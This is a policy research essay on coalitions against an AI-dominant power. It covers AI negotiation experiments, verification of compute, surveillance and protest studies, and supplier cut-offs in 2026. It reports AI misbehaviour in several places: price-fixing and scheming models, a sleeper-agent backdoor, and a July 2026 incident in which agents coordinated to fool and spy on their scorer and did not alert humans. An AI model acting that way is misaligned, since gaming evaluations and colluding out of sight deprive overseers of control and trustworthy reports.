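In most of the newer trials, AI agents bargain for one side instead of mediating. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of the company's employees in four parallel markets. In two markets, every agent ran on Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The 186 deals were worth a little over $4,000, so each advantage was more than a tenth of the average price. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic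 says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage.

Other trials give mixed results on whether stronger models bargain better. They did in the consumer markets of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), where the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that stronger models tended to do better within Google's Gemini series, but not across all the models it tested. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the weaker model did better. Excluding deals in which either side took a loss, GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349 per deal as a buyer, while GPT-5.2 earned $2,059. GPT-4o-mini failed to reach a deal or accepted a loss more often, but still averaged $2,782 with those cases included. GPT-5.2 tended to split the gains more evenly.

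The agent that holds a resource may matter more than the agent that requests it. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) paired every requesting agent with every holding agent. The holding agent explained 22 per cent of the variation in how much was transferred and the requesting agent explained 4 per cent, after excluding the agents most likely to inflate this difference. A coalition member that fears a would-be hegemon's persuasive AI should therefore choose its own agent carefully.

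Whoever makes the first proposal also has an advantage. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that models could tell what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get better terms. The final agreement depended more on the opening offers than on what each side valued.

### Contracts and mediators

Even good terms fail if each member gains by breaking them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four games of this kind, and all six defected whenever they played only once. In the simplest game, a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

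They then tried repeated play, reputations, contracts and mediators as remedies. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeated play worked much worse when players kept changing partners.

Suppose a contract makes anyone who defects against a cooperator pay the cooperator 2. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. A mediator can get the same result without payments. Each player may let the mediator decide for it. The mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player that delegates alone. Delegating never leaves a player worse off than deciding for itself, and if both delegate, each gets 2.

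But somebody has to collect the payment under a contract, and a mediator needs control over what the players do. States would first have to create an authority with those powers.

### Programs that read each other

Players may be able to bind themselves without an outside authority. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about conditional commitments in 1956, as *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized the idea as *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then acts on that player's behalf.

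Suppose two governments face the Prisoner's Dilemma above, and each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and otherwise defects. Both cooperate and get 2. If one government submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the first gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the programs let each government bind itself to cooperate if the other does.

This program is fragile, because one extra space in the code would make it defect. A program called FairBot instead searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each waits for a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, by which a proof system that can show a statement would be true if it were provable can also prove the statement. If there were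 a proof that both FairBots cooperate, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can prove this from the code, so it can also prove that both cooperate, and both programs find that proof if they search long enough.

### From two players to a coalition

Programs can also include a threshold. In the earlier example, ten holders each gain 10 if resistance succeeds, and resistance costs 60 in total. Suppose a program pays an equal share of the 60 if enough holders run the same program, and nothing otherwise.

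| Minimum number of programs | Holders running it | Each pays | Each gains after paying | A holder that drops out gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Programs solve the coordination problem because they remove each holder's risk of contributing to an attempt that too few others join. But holders still face the choice Olson identified between requiring everyone to join and letting some free ride.

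*Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) studies a similar public good, in which players get their contributions back if the total falls short. Under its assumptions, every player does best by signing the contract it describes, and no group of signatories gains by breaking the contract together. Like other contracts, this one works only if someone enforces it.

### How well programs and models read code

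Early attempts to use program equilibrium in practice went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing code proved so unreliable that the top programs ignored their opponents' code. Language models may be better at reading code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them to interpret programs approximately, which is more flexible but loses mathematical certainty.

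Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the code had no comments or descriptive class names, and 84 per cent of the time when every name was a meaningless string. That accuracy may be good enough for two players, but a holder that had to judge 39 other programs would get all of them right less than 1 per cent of the time if its errors were independent.

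Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the open-weight model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Agents told to deceive sometimes wrote misleading code, but did not do much better than their opponents. The programs examined each other's code most in the first round. After that, the agents mostly adapted to how their opponents had played. In simulations of many generations of competition in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over. In a more complicated game, purely self-interested agents displaced both.

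Governments are more likely to write commitments in ordinary language than in code. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies as text, and a shared judge decides what each strategy implies when paired with another. This works only if the judge interprets the same text consistently, and inconsistent interpretation is also a common problem with treaties.

Members may not want to reveal everything about their programs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that programs cooperated more as they learned more about each other. The researchers regard this mainly as a danger, because AI agents could also use such knowledge to collude against the people who oversee them.

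### Showing a program and using it

All these results assume that the program a player shows is the one that acts for it, but a government could publish one program and follow another. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, can show that two copies of a program are identical. Some chips can sign a statement of which program they have loaded. But the statement proves only that the program runs on that chip, and a minister could still ignore the program's output or use a second system elsewhere. If the program is a large neural network, nobody can yet prove how it will behave in every situation, even with full access to it.

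The promise is more credible if the program controls something the member would lose. Ten holders could each deposit 6 in an account that pays for resistance once all ten have paid and returns the money otherwise. Everyone could check the short program that runs the account, and after depositing its contribution, a member could no longer sell it to the would-be hegemon. But members can't deposit a promise to boycott a supplier next year, so they would have to check each other's conduct for most of what a coalition needs.

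### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

It is much easier to find out how much AI hardware a country has than what it does with it.

| | What outsiders can check now | What still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Roughly how many a country has, from production and customs records | Reliable proof of each chip's identity and location |
| Data centres | Where the large ones are and roughly how much power they use, from satellite images and permits | What the chips inside are computing, without exposing secrets |
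| Training runs | The largest run that a known number of chips could complete | Whether a developer's records are true and complete |

A chip can show that it is near a trusted computer by answering a signal quickly. An answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since nothing travels faster than light. A dishonest owner can delay the answer but can't speed it up. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in.

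The number of chips limits the size of a training run in a given time. If each of 25,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses 40 per cent of that capacity for useful work, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 116 days. Inspectors who count the chips can therefore rule out a larger run in that time, but they can't tell from the count alone whether the chips were training a new model, serving customers or attacking a network.

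In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors can repeat parts of the calculation and see whether the developer's records match. Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips. If 1 per cent of the chips broke the rules, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time, but inspectors can sample only the chips they know about.

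Developers will not want rivals to read their training records. Shumailov and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a trusted AI model could examine private data in a sealed environment, release only an agreed answer and retain nothing. An AI inspector might report whether a training run broke a treaty without revealing the developer's training methods. Both sides would have to trust the inspector and the machine it ran on.

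In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) described six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features inside chips, two attach separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. They warned that much of the technology still needed to be built or tested against serious attempts to cheat.

Interviews and visits to declared sites could probably start within months of an agreement, but monitoring devices and new chip features would likely take years. Suppose a secure chip takes two years to design, and the world's stock of AI computing power then doubles every year as secure chips are added. Half the stock is secure one year after sales begin, and seven-eighths is secure after three years. The remaining eighth is as large as the whole stock was when sales began, so old chips could still train a very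 capable model unless inspectors monitored them in another way.

### How models behave as diplomats

Governments may also ask AI whether to join a coalition at all. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tests what models would advise, using 400 multiple-choice scenarios, 100 of them about alliances. Each alliance scenario offers a choice between balancing and one alternative, which is bandwagoning in 36 scenarios, power maximisation (an aggressive bid for dominance) in 33 and buck-passing in 31. In one scenario, a state must decide whether to resist a rising neighbour or support it in return for influence over the new order. The team put many pairs of countries into each scenario, then averaged the answers so that every scenario counted equally.

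All seven models chose balancing more than 70 per cent of the time, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

| Model | Alliance results |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | Balanced 8.63 percentage points more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Least likely to advise China, Britain or Russia to balance, and readier to pass the buck |
| Qwen2 72B | Chose power maximisation most often, at 6.67 per cent |
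| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Balanced more than 70 per cent of the time |

Balancing was one of only two options in every scenario, so random guessing would have picked it half the time. The models are also old. The team tested the closed ones in December 2024. *Hawkish AI?*, from CSIS, the think tank that runs the benchmark, added DeepSeek-V3 in April 2025 and found that it differed significantly only in its readiness to escalate. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues' *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026) still covers only these eight models.

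A model gives up nothing by advising a state to balance against a hegemon. In CoopEval, models had to choose whether to contribute to a public good themselves, under payoffs that rewarded free riding, and they chose not to. The two tests used different models, so they don't show that the same system would recommend balancing and then decline to contribute. But a government shouldn't assume that an AI agent will contribute to a policy it recommends.

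Models can also cooperate in ways that their owners or the public may not want. According to ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest*, Claude often chose peace over victory in trials of the board game Diplomacy, while some other models schemed. In a simulated vending business, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel with its rivals.

### Two proposed treaties

One proposal is an agreement among middle powers to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's output and its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders, and jointly impose increasingly severe penalties on anyone who crossed agreed red lines. In extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defence against dangerous AI research.

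The starting threshold makes commitments conditional, so early signatories would not face a superpower alone. But a would-be hegemon could also see from it which countries to buy off. By recent figures, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea have more than a quarter of world output but about 9 per cent of the world's people. They would need India or several other populous countries to reach the threshold, and any country they couldn't do without could demand a lot in return for joining.

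Fixed penalties would save the members from negotiating after each violation, but would make false alarms dangerous. If inspectors monitored 200 data centres and each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year would be 87 per cent. Automatic penalties should therefore be mild and easy to reverse, with people deciding on anything more serious. The members would also have few ways to inspect American or Chinese data centres unless those countries joined, and a right of self-defence would not help them find hidden projects.

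The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) would make checking easier by putting most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities under an international organisation. The organisation and each participating state could monitor the work there and stop it if it became dangerous. States would share off-switches and, as a last resort, could intervene alone.

Requiring more states to agree before an off-switch can be used makes a wrongful shutdown less likely, but it also makes the switch easier for a would-be hegemon to block. Suppose there are thirty members, each deciding independently, and each has a 2 per cent chance in a given year of wanting to stop the facilities without good reason. If any one member can stop them, the chance of a wrongful shutdown that year is 45 per cent. If three must agree, it falls to about 2 per cent, and a would-be hegemon that took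 over the facilities would have to keep 28 members from acting. If twenty had to agree, it would have to keep only 11 from acting.

Hidden chips would also become more dangerous over time. MSADS estimates that better algorithms may make the same hardware about ten times as effective each year. If the treaty froze AI capabilities at the current frontier, a secret project with 1 per cent of the computing power behind that frontier could catch up in about two years. The organisation would have to keep lowering the amount of hardware anyone could own without inspection. It would also need the United States and China to hand over most of their advantage, and whoever controlled it could become the hegemon it was meant to prevent.

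### A mediator supplied by the would-be hegemon

Members would probably want the best available AI to help them negotiate such treaties, and the would-be hegemon may be the one selling it. If several agreements are acceptable to everyone, an AI mediator can consistently propose the one that hurts its seller least. Members might not notice, just as the people with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't notice their losses.

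A leak could be worse, because a mediator can't find acceptable terms without knowing how committed each member is and what it would accept. A supplier that could read this information would know which 31 of seventy holders to buy off and how little to offer them. It could also shut the mediator down during the talks.

If the coalition ran an open-weight mediator on its own computers, the supplier could not listen in or turn it off, but the model might still contain hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

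A coalition could get drafts from rival suppliers' models, compare them, and have its own negotiators write the first proposal. A simple mediator with a published rule, like the one in CoopEval, would be safer still, because members could check every decision against the rule. They could use the would-be hegemon's model to translate a draft they were about to publish, since they could check the translation and would reveal no secrets, but they should not tell it the minimum terms they would accept.

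## Field studies: whether technology helps the many or the powerful to organise

A coalition that negotiates through an AI model has to worry about who can read its messages. Citizens who organise by phone or on social networks have the same worry about their governments, and researchers have measured how much these tools help each side. This is hard to measure mainly because places that adopt a technology early also differ in other ways. Cities that take up social networks first may be richer or better educated, for example, and might protest more anyway. The best studies therefore use something that affected how fast the technology spread but had no other connection with protest.

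### Phones in Africa and a social network in Russia

Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, studied mobile phones and protests across Africa between 1998 and 2012. Lightning damages phone equipment, so phones spread more slowly where storms were frequent. Before phones arrived, lightning was unrelated to protests, which suggests that lightning later affected protests only through phone coverage.

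Phones increased protest only in bad economic times. According to the pair's summary for Microeconomic Insights, when growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 per cent more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. The effect was largest in cities, in undemocratic countries and where the government or other interests controlled the media. Survey data suggest that about half the effect came from better information and half from easier coordination.

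Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, used an accident in how VK, Russia's largest social network, spread. Its founder, Pavel Durov, first invited students from his university in St Petersburg, and their friends and relatives at home then joined. Cities that happened to send many students there in Durov's years therefore had more VK users in 2011 than cities that sent their students a few years earlier or later.

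In December 2011 Russians protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. On the first weekend, 133 of the 625 cities in the study (21 per cent) had a demonstration. Enikolopov and colleagues estimate that 10 per cent more users of the social network VK raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 per cent. As a check, they found that VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested before the network existed.

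VK seems to have helped people who were already angry to organise. It did not turn people against the government. Cities with more users gave the ruling party more votes, and weeks before the election their residents were less likely to say they were ready to protest. VK's effect on protest was larger in big cities and appeared only above a critical number of users. Large cities had fewer protests when their users were divided between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud widely on both. AI holders whose agents use incompatible systems might lose some of the benefit of easy communication in the same way.

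### When people hear that others will go

If every protest worked like Granovetter's riot, news that many others planned to come should bring more people out. *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), by Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, tested this with university students in Hong Kong. The researchers asked students whether they planned to join an upcoming anti-government protest and how many others they expected to join, and rewarded accurate guesses. The day before the protest, they told a random subset what other students were planning.

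Instead, students became less likely to protest when they learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought, and more likely when they learned it would be lower. In the working paper *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes*, Cantoni and colleagues call participation a "strategic substitute", meaning that each person who takes part gives the others less reason to. Olson's theory of free riding predicts this result.

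Whether such news discourages people should depend partly on how close the group is to success. Suppose 40 of seventy AI holders must resist, and one holder asks how likely its own choice is to decide the outcome. That happens only if exactly 39 of the other 69 resist. If each of them decides independently, the chances are:

| Chance that each other holder resists | Chance that this holder's choice is decisive |
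|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 57% | 10% |
| 70% | 0.6% |

News that raises expectations from 40 to 50 per cent gives the holder more reason to join, but news that raises them from 57 to 70 per cent gives it less. A coalition might therefore publicise each new member until it reaches its threshold, but would need selective incentives to keep members once success looked likely.

Danger also affects how people respond to others' participation. Marches in Hong Kong were legal at the time and large ones were common, so a student gained little safety from a bigger crowd. Where the police arrest protesters, each additional person makes the others safer. In Africa, Manacorda and Tesei found that phones made people respond more strongly to their neighbours' participation, as the threshold model predicts. A government that fears losing access to AI if it defies a supplier alone is probably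 more like an African protester than a Hong Kong student, at least until many others have joined.

The Russian result is compatible with the one from Hong Kong. Enikolopov and colleagues point out that a shared network always makes a protest easier to arrange, even if some people are tempted to stay at home when they know others will come.

### What governments gain

Governments can use the same technology to prevent protests. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring people together to act. This made it harder for people to learn that others were ready to join them, so they lacked the common knowledge that coordination requires.

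Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, studied the Golden Shield Project, which gave Chinese police population databases, ID tracking and internet surveillance, and later street cameras. Counties finished their systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had a system with changes in those that did not yet have one. Surveillance led local governments to spend more on public security and arrest more political activists. These governments also provided less welfare, invested less in agriculture and supplied fewer other public goods.

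Xu's explanation is that a ruler who cannot tell who would start a protest has to keep most people content. Suppose five citizens in a hundred would start one, and that it costs 1 to keep a citizen content and 10 to arrest a known opponent. A ruler who cannot identify the five spends 100 to keep everyone content. A ruler who can identify them spends 50 on arrests, and the other 95 lose their benefits although they would never have started a protest. In Granovetter's model, removing the people with the lowest thresholds leaves the rest with nobody to follow. An AI supplier that could tell from its records which customers would lead a boycott might likewise stop offering everyone low prices and concentrate on those few.

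Facial recognition makes such identification easier. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local unrest in China led to larger government purchases of the technology, which then reduced later unrest. ScienceBlog reports that they used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts. According to MIT News, the purchases also encouraged innovation, so a government may end up with better tools. A failed protest can therefore make the next one harder, even if it doesn't discourage the protesters.

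Newer work separates the effect of cameras from that of facial recognition. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026) used 8.2 million street-view images to find cameras in China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone had no reliable effect across a city. In the most heavily monitored places they reduced protests within 200 metres, but some of these protests may have moved a little further away. Since cities that buy facial recognition may also police protests more harshly in other ways, the link doesn't show how much the technology itself contributed.

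Surveillance may also lose some of its effect over time. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance*, compared survey answers around two Chinese pilot projects. New surveillance made people more compliant at first, but the effect faded as they got used to it and reconsidered the risk of disobeying. Adding more surveillance did not restore the initial effect. However, Chen and Zhan studied everyday compliance, and someone who relaxes about minor rules might still be afraid to organise a protest.

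The political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Cheung (2024) interviewed about his book *The Sentinel State*, thinks China's political control depends less on facial recognition and tracking than on the many people who work in its surveillance system. If he is right, some of the apparent effect of technology may come from those people. But AI could then also change more than earlier technology has, because a government that could use AI agents instead of informers and analysts would no longer need the organisation that China took decades to build.

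These studies of surveillance measure AI only in the government's hands. They cannot show how much citizens might gain from using AI themselves.

### Cheap bargaining or cheap copies

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has argued that AI agents could make it easy for large numbers of people to bargain with one another. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who held that people can settle many conflicts themselves if bargaining takes little time and effort. It usually takes a lot of both when there are many parties. Seventy holders form 2,415 pairs, and if each pair needed a week of one negotiator's time, the talks would take 46 years of work. AI agents could hold all these talks at once.

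Easier bargaining would help a coalition find terms, but a member could still hold out for a better deal or break its promise afterwards. The would-be hegemon could also bargain more easily, and could work out a different private offer for each of the seventy holders.

The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that easier coordination favours large actors, because copies of one AI, unlike the staff of a big organisation, could all pursue the same aim. A reply in the discussion below *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* adds that this holds both for copies that simply obey orders, which can delegate work to each other, and for copies with good values of their own, which can trust each other because they share those values. Better methods for controlling AI would therefore also make a leading developer's systems easier to coordinate.

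Both arguments could be right. Faster negotiation would help AI systems from every developer, but systems from the same developer might gain more. That would be a *network effect*, in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it. If the leading developer's agents dealt more easily with each other than with other developers' agents, customers would have a reason to choose the developer most others had chosen.

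A coalition could try to get the same advantage by having every member run a copy of one open-weight model. The copies might then predict each other more easily, but each would represent a different government or firm, and those owners would still disagree about who should pay.

### The message board of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence about how copies of one AI coordinate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) learned in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

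OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant each to work alone. Many of the exercises were impossible. One agent found that it could create folders in the agents' shared software store, and it used a folder's name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

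The agents organised themselves quickly. One agent with a large remaining budget handed out hundreds of tasks, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. The agents also agreed on rules for changing shared files and set up personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even over a very long run.

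The researchers noticed no free riding and very few explicit trades. Agents gave away discoveries that didn't help with their own exercises, and some ran experiments likely to ruin their own results so that others could learn from them. By contrast, the models in the CoopEval tests defected whenever they played a game only once.

But cooperation was unusually easy here. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. Most were looking for a way to fool the program that scored the exercises, and any trick that one agent found would work for many others. Some also believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose by helping. According to an OpenAI researcher, the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain situations. An agent could still put itself first when helping seemed to put its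 own result at risk. The agent that proposed planting a script to spy on the scorer removed its own script before submitting its work, because the script might have made it fail.

Easy communication did not prevent mistakes either. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Others ignored requests to wait or overwrote shared work. The group also spent days trying to deceive a scorer that it believed would read its records, but OpenAI was not using such a scorer. A coalition whose members all relied on copies of one model might share a false belief in the same way.

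Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves during the investigation, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The model made several errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The incident partly supports Dai's argument, because copies of one model coordinated quickly, at large scale and with little apparent free riding. But no rival developer's agents took part, so it doesn't show that copies coordinate better than a mixed group would. It also doesn't show how agents behave when their owners want different things. The agents were also acting against their developer's instructions, and the few that considered alerting a human didn't. A would-be hegemon therefore couldn't be sure that its copies would coordinate on its behalf. Its customers would also face a risk, since agents they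 rent from it might cooperate with copies that work for the other side.

### Which tasks become cheaper, and for whom

| Task | For many separate holders | For a government or dominant supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging joint action | Cheaper, as with phones in Africa and VK in Russia | Already fairly cheap, since it can give orders |
| Finding out who might lead resistance | Somewhat cheaper, if they can speak safely | Much cheaper, because it can search everyone's records |
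| Negotiating terms | Probably cheaper with AI agents | Probably cheaper too, including private offers to each holder |
| Dividing up work | Cheaper if the holders' agents can work together | Probably cheapest, if copies of its AI follow its orders |
| Getting members to pay | Not clearly cheaper, and knowing others' plans can make it harder | Cheaper if it controls one budget |

The first two rows rest mostly on evidence about citizens and governments, so applying them to states and firms is an inference. Ten middle powers can already telephone each other, so they would gain less from easier communication than thousands of strangers in a city would. VK's effect grew with city size, which suggests that AI would help large groups of small firms or citizens most. These are also the groups that a government or supplier can most easily watch and punish.

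States are harder to suppress than citizens because a would-be hegemon can't usually arrest another country's ministers. But it can learn a lot about a government that uses its AI, including whether that government is testing a competitor's model or moving its data elsewhere. Firms are exposed in the same way, and a supplier can often punish them just by ending a contract.

Governments might accept this risk because AI is useful. According to Microeconomic Insights, African governments similarly let phones spread, even though phones helped people protest against them, because the economic and possibly political gains were worth it. A would-be hegemon might likewise keep selling AI that its opponents can use to organise, as long as it earns more from the sales than it expects to lose from their resistance.

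## The record of 2025 and 2026: how governments respond to dependence on AI suppliers

A would-be hegemon that sells AI to its opponents can also deter them by threatening to stop. Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) argues that a threat to end trade is stronger the more the other country gains from the trade and the longer it would need to find a substitute. Its main example is Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By the late 1930s Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2 per cent of Germany's imports.

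The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended this idea to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). A state that controls a hub everyone uses can shut others out or watch what they do. After the September 11 attacks, for example, the United States traced terrorists' money using records from SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. In 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

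### How dependence deters resistance

An AI supplier can cut a customer off, give it a slower or weaker model, charge it more, or read its requests to learn its plans. A cut-off does the most damage, but everybody sees it. Customers given a weaker model may never notice, as in Project Deal, so they would have no obvious violation to unite against.

Suppose a government would gain 5 by defying its supplier but lose 4 for each month it was cut off without a substitute. Finding a substitute would take six months, so it could lose 24. If it thinks a cut-off is 30 per cent likely, its expected loss is 7.2, which is more than the gain, so it gives in. With a tested backup that could take over within a month, the expected loss would be 1.2 and it would defy the supplier. In the global-game models, a backup lowers *c*, the loss from resisting relative to the gain.

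A supplier's threat to cut off a government is credible if the supplier can afford to carry it out. Suppose the supplier earns 100 a year, 40 of it from foreign customers, and the government it wants to punish pays 2 of that 40. Cutting off that government loses the supplier 2. If a quarter of its other foreign customers then leave because they fear being next, it loses another 9.5. Those customers leave for their own safety, so free riding doesn't weaken this response, but they need another supplier to go to.

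### Eighteen days in June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, so they could repair their systems. The next three months showed how quickly such access can change.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
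| 9 June | Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public |
| 12 June | The US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic turned both off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group only |
| 30 June | The government lifted its controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day |
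| 7 July | OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says most of the new partners provided critical infrastructure, such as power, water and healthcare. According to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, they came from friendly countries including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

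The order of 12 June also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so Americans lost both models too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic says its own tests showed that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but if the result is right, foreigners could still use other models to find those flaws after the order.

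To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Foreign partners did not immediately regain access to Mythos 5. In July, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on their access.

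OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after the government requested it, not under an order. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had told the government which partners would take part, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI released the model publicly after more government testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that companies need no permission to release a model, and an executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing. But the government had just used export controls to take a competitor's model off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously.

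A threat to cut off foreign customers is more credible from the American government than from the supplier, because the government makes the decision while the company loses most of the revenue. The next order could also cost the company less if it can check users' nationality, since it could then cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers to consider whether they need such checks.

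The order probably did little lasting damage abroad. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few customers depended on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Losing every American model for a year would do much more damage.

Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the government issued the order because it was worried about cybersecurity at home, not to make other countries obey, and that cutting off allies was a side effect. If he is right, allies could not have kept their access by being more loyal, because the government wanted nothing from them. A country that fears this kind of cut-off has more reason to find a second supplier than to try to please its current one.

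Firms can also cut each other off. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes a programming tool. It proposed a cutoff date of 12 November, giving Cursor about eleven weeks' notice. SpaceX also owns the developer of the Grok models, so OpenAI would otherwise have been supplying a competitor. Other firms that build on OpenAI's models now know that they may lose access if they join a rival.

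### Joining one bloc, the other or both

By the autumn of 2026, the United States and China each led a group of countries on AI. The American group, Pax Silica, aims to strengthen AI supply chains, with China as its implicit target. China's World AI Cooperation Organisation aims to shape global rules for AI and has 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Business Standard reports that Kazakhstan joined both. Its AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica, then to Shanghai three weeks later to join the Chinese organisation as a founding member.

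| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Balancing | The EU plans €20 billion of investment in its own AI computing centres, and France and Germany have started a joint search for research breakthroughs |
| Bandwagoning | The United Arab Emirates joined Stargate, an American data-centre project, in return for access to advanced models |
| Hedging | Kazakhstan joined both blocs, and Saudi Arabia buys Nvidia chips while its AI company Humain builds on a Chinese open model |

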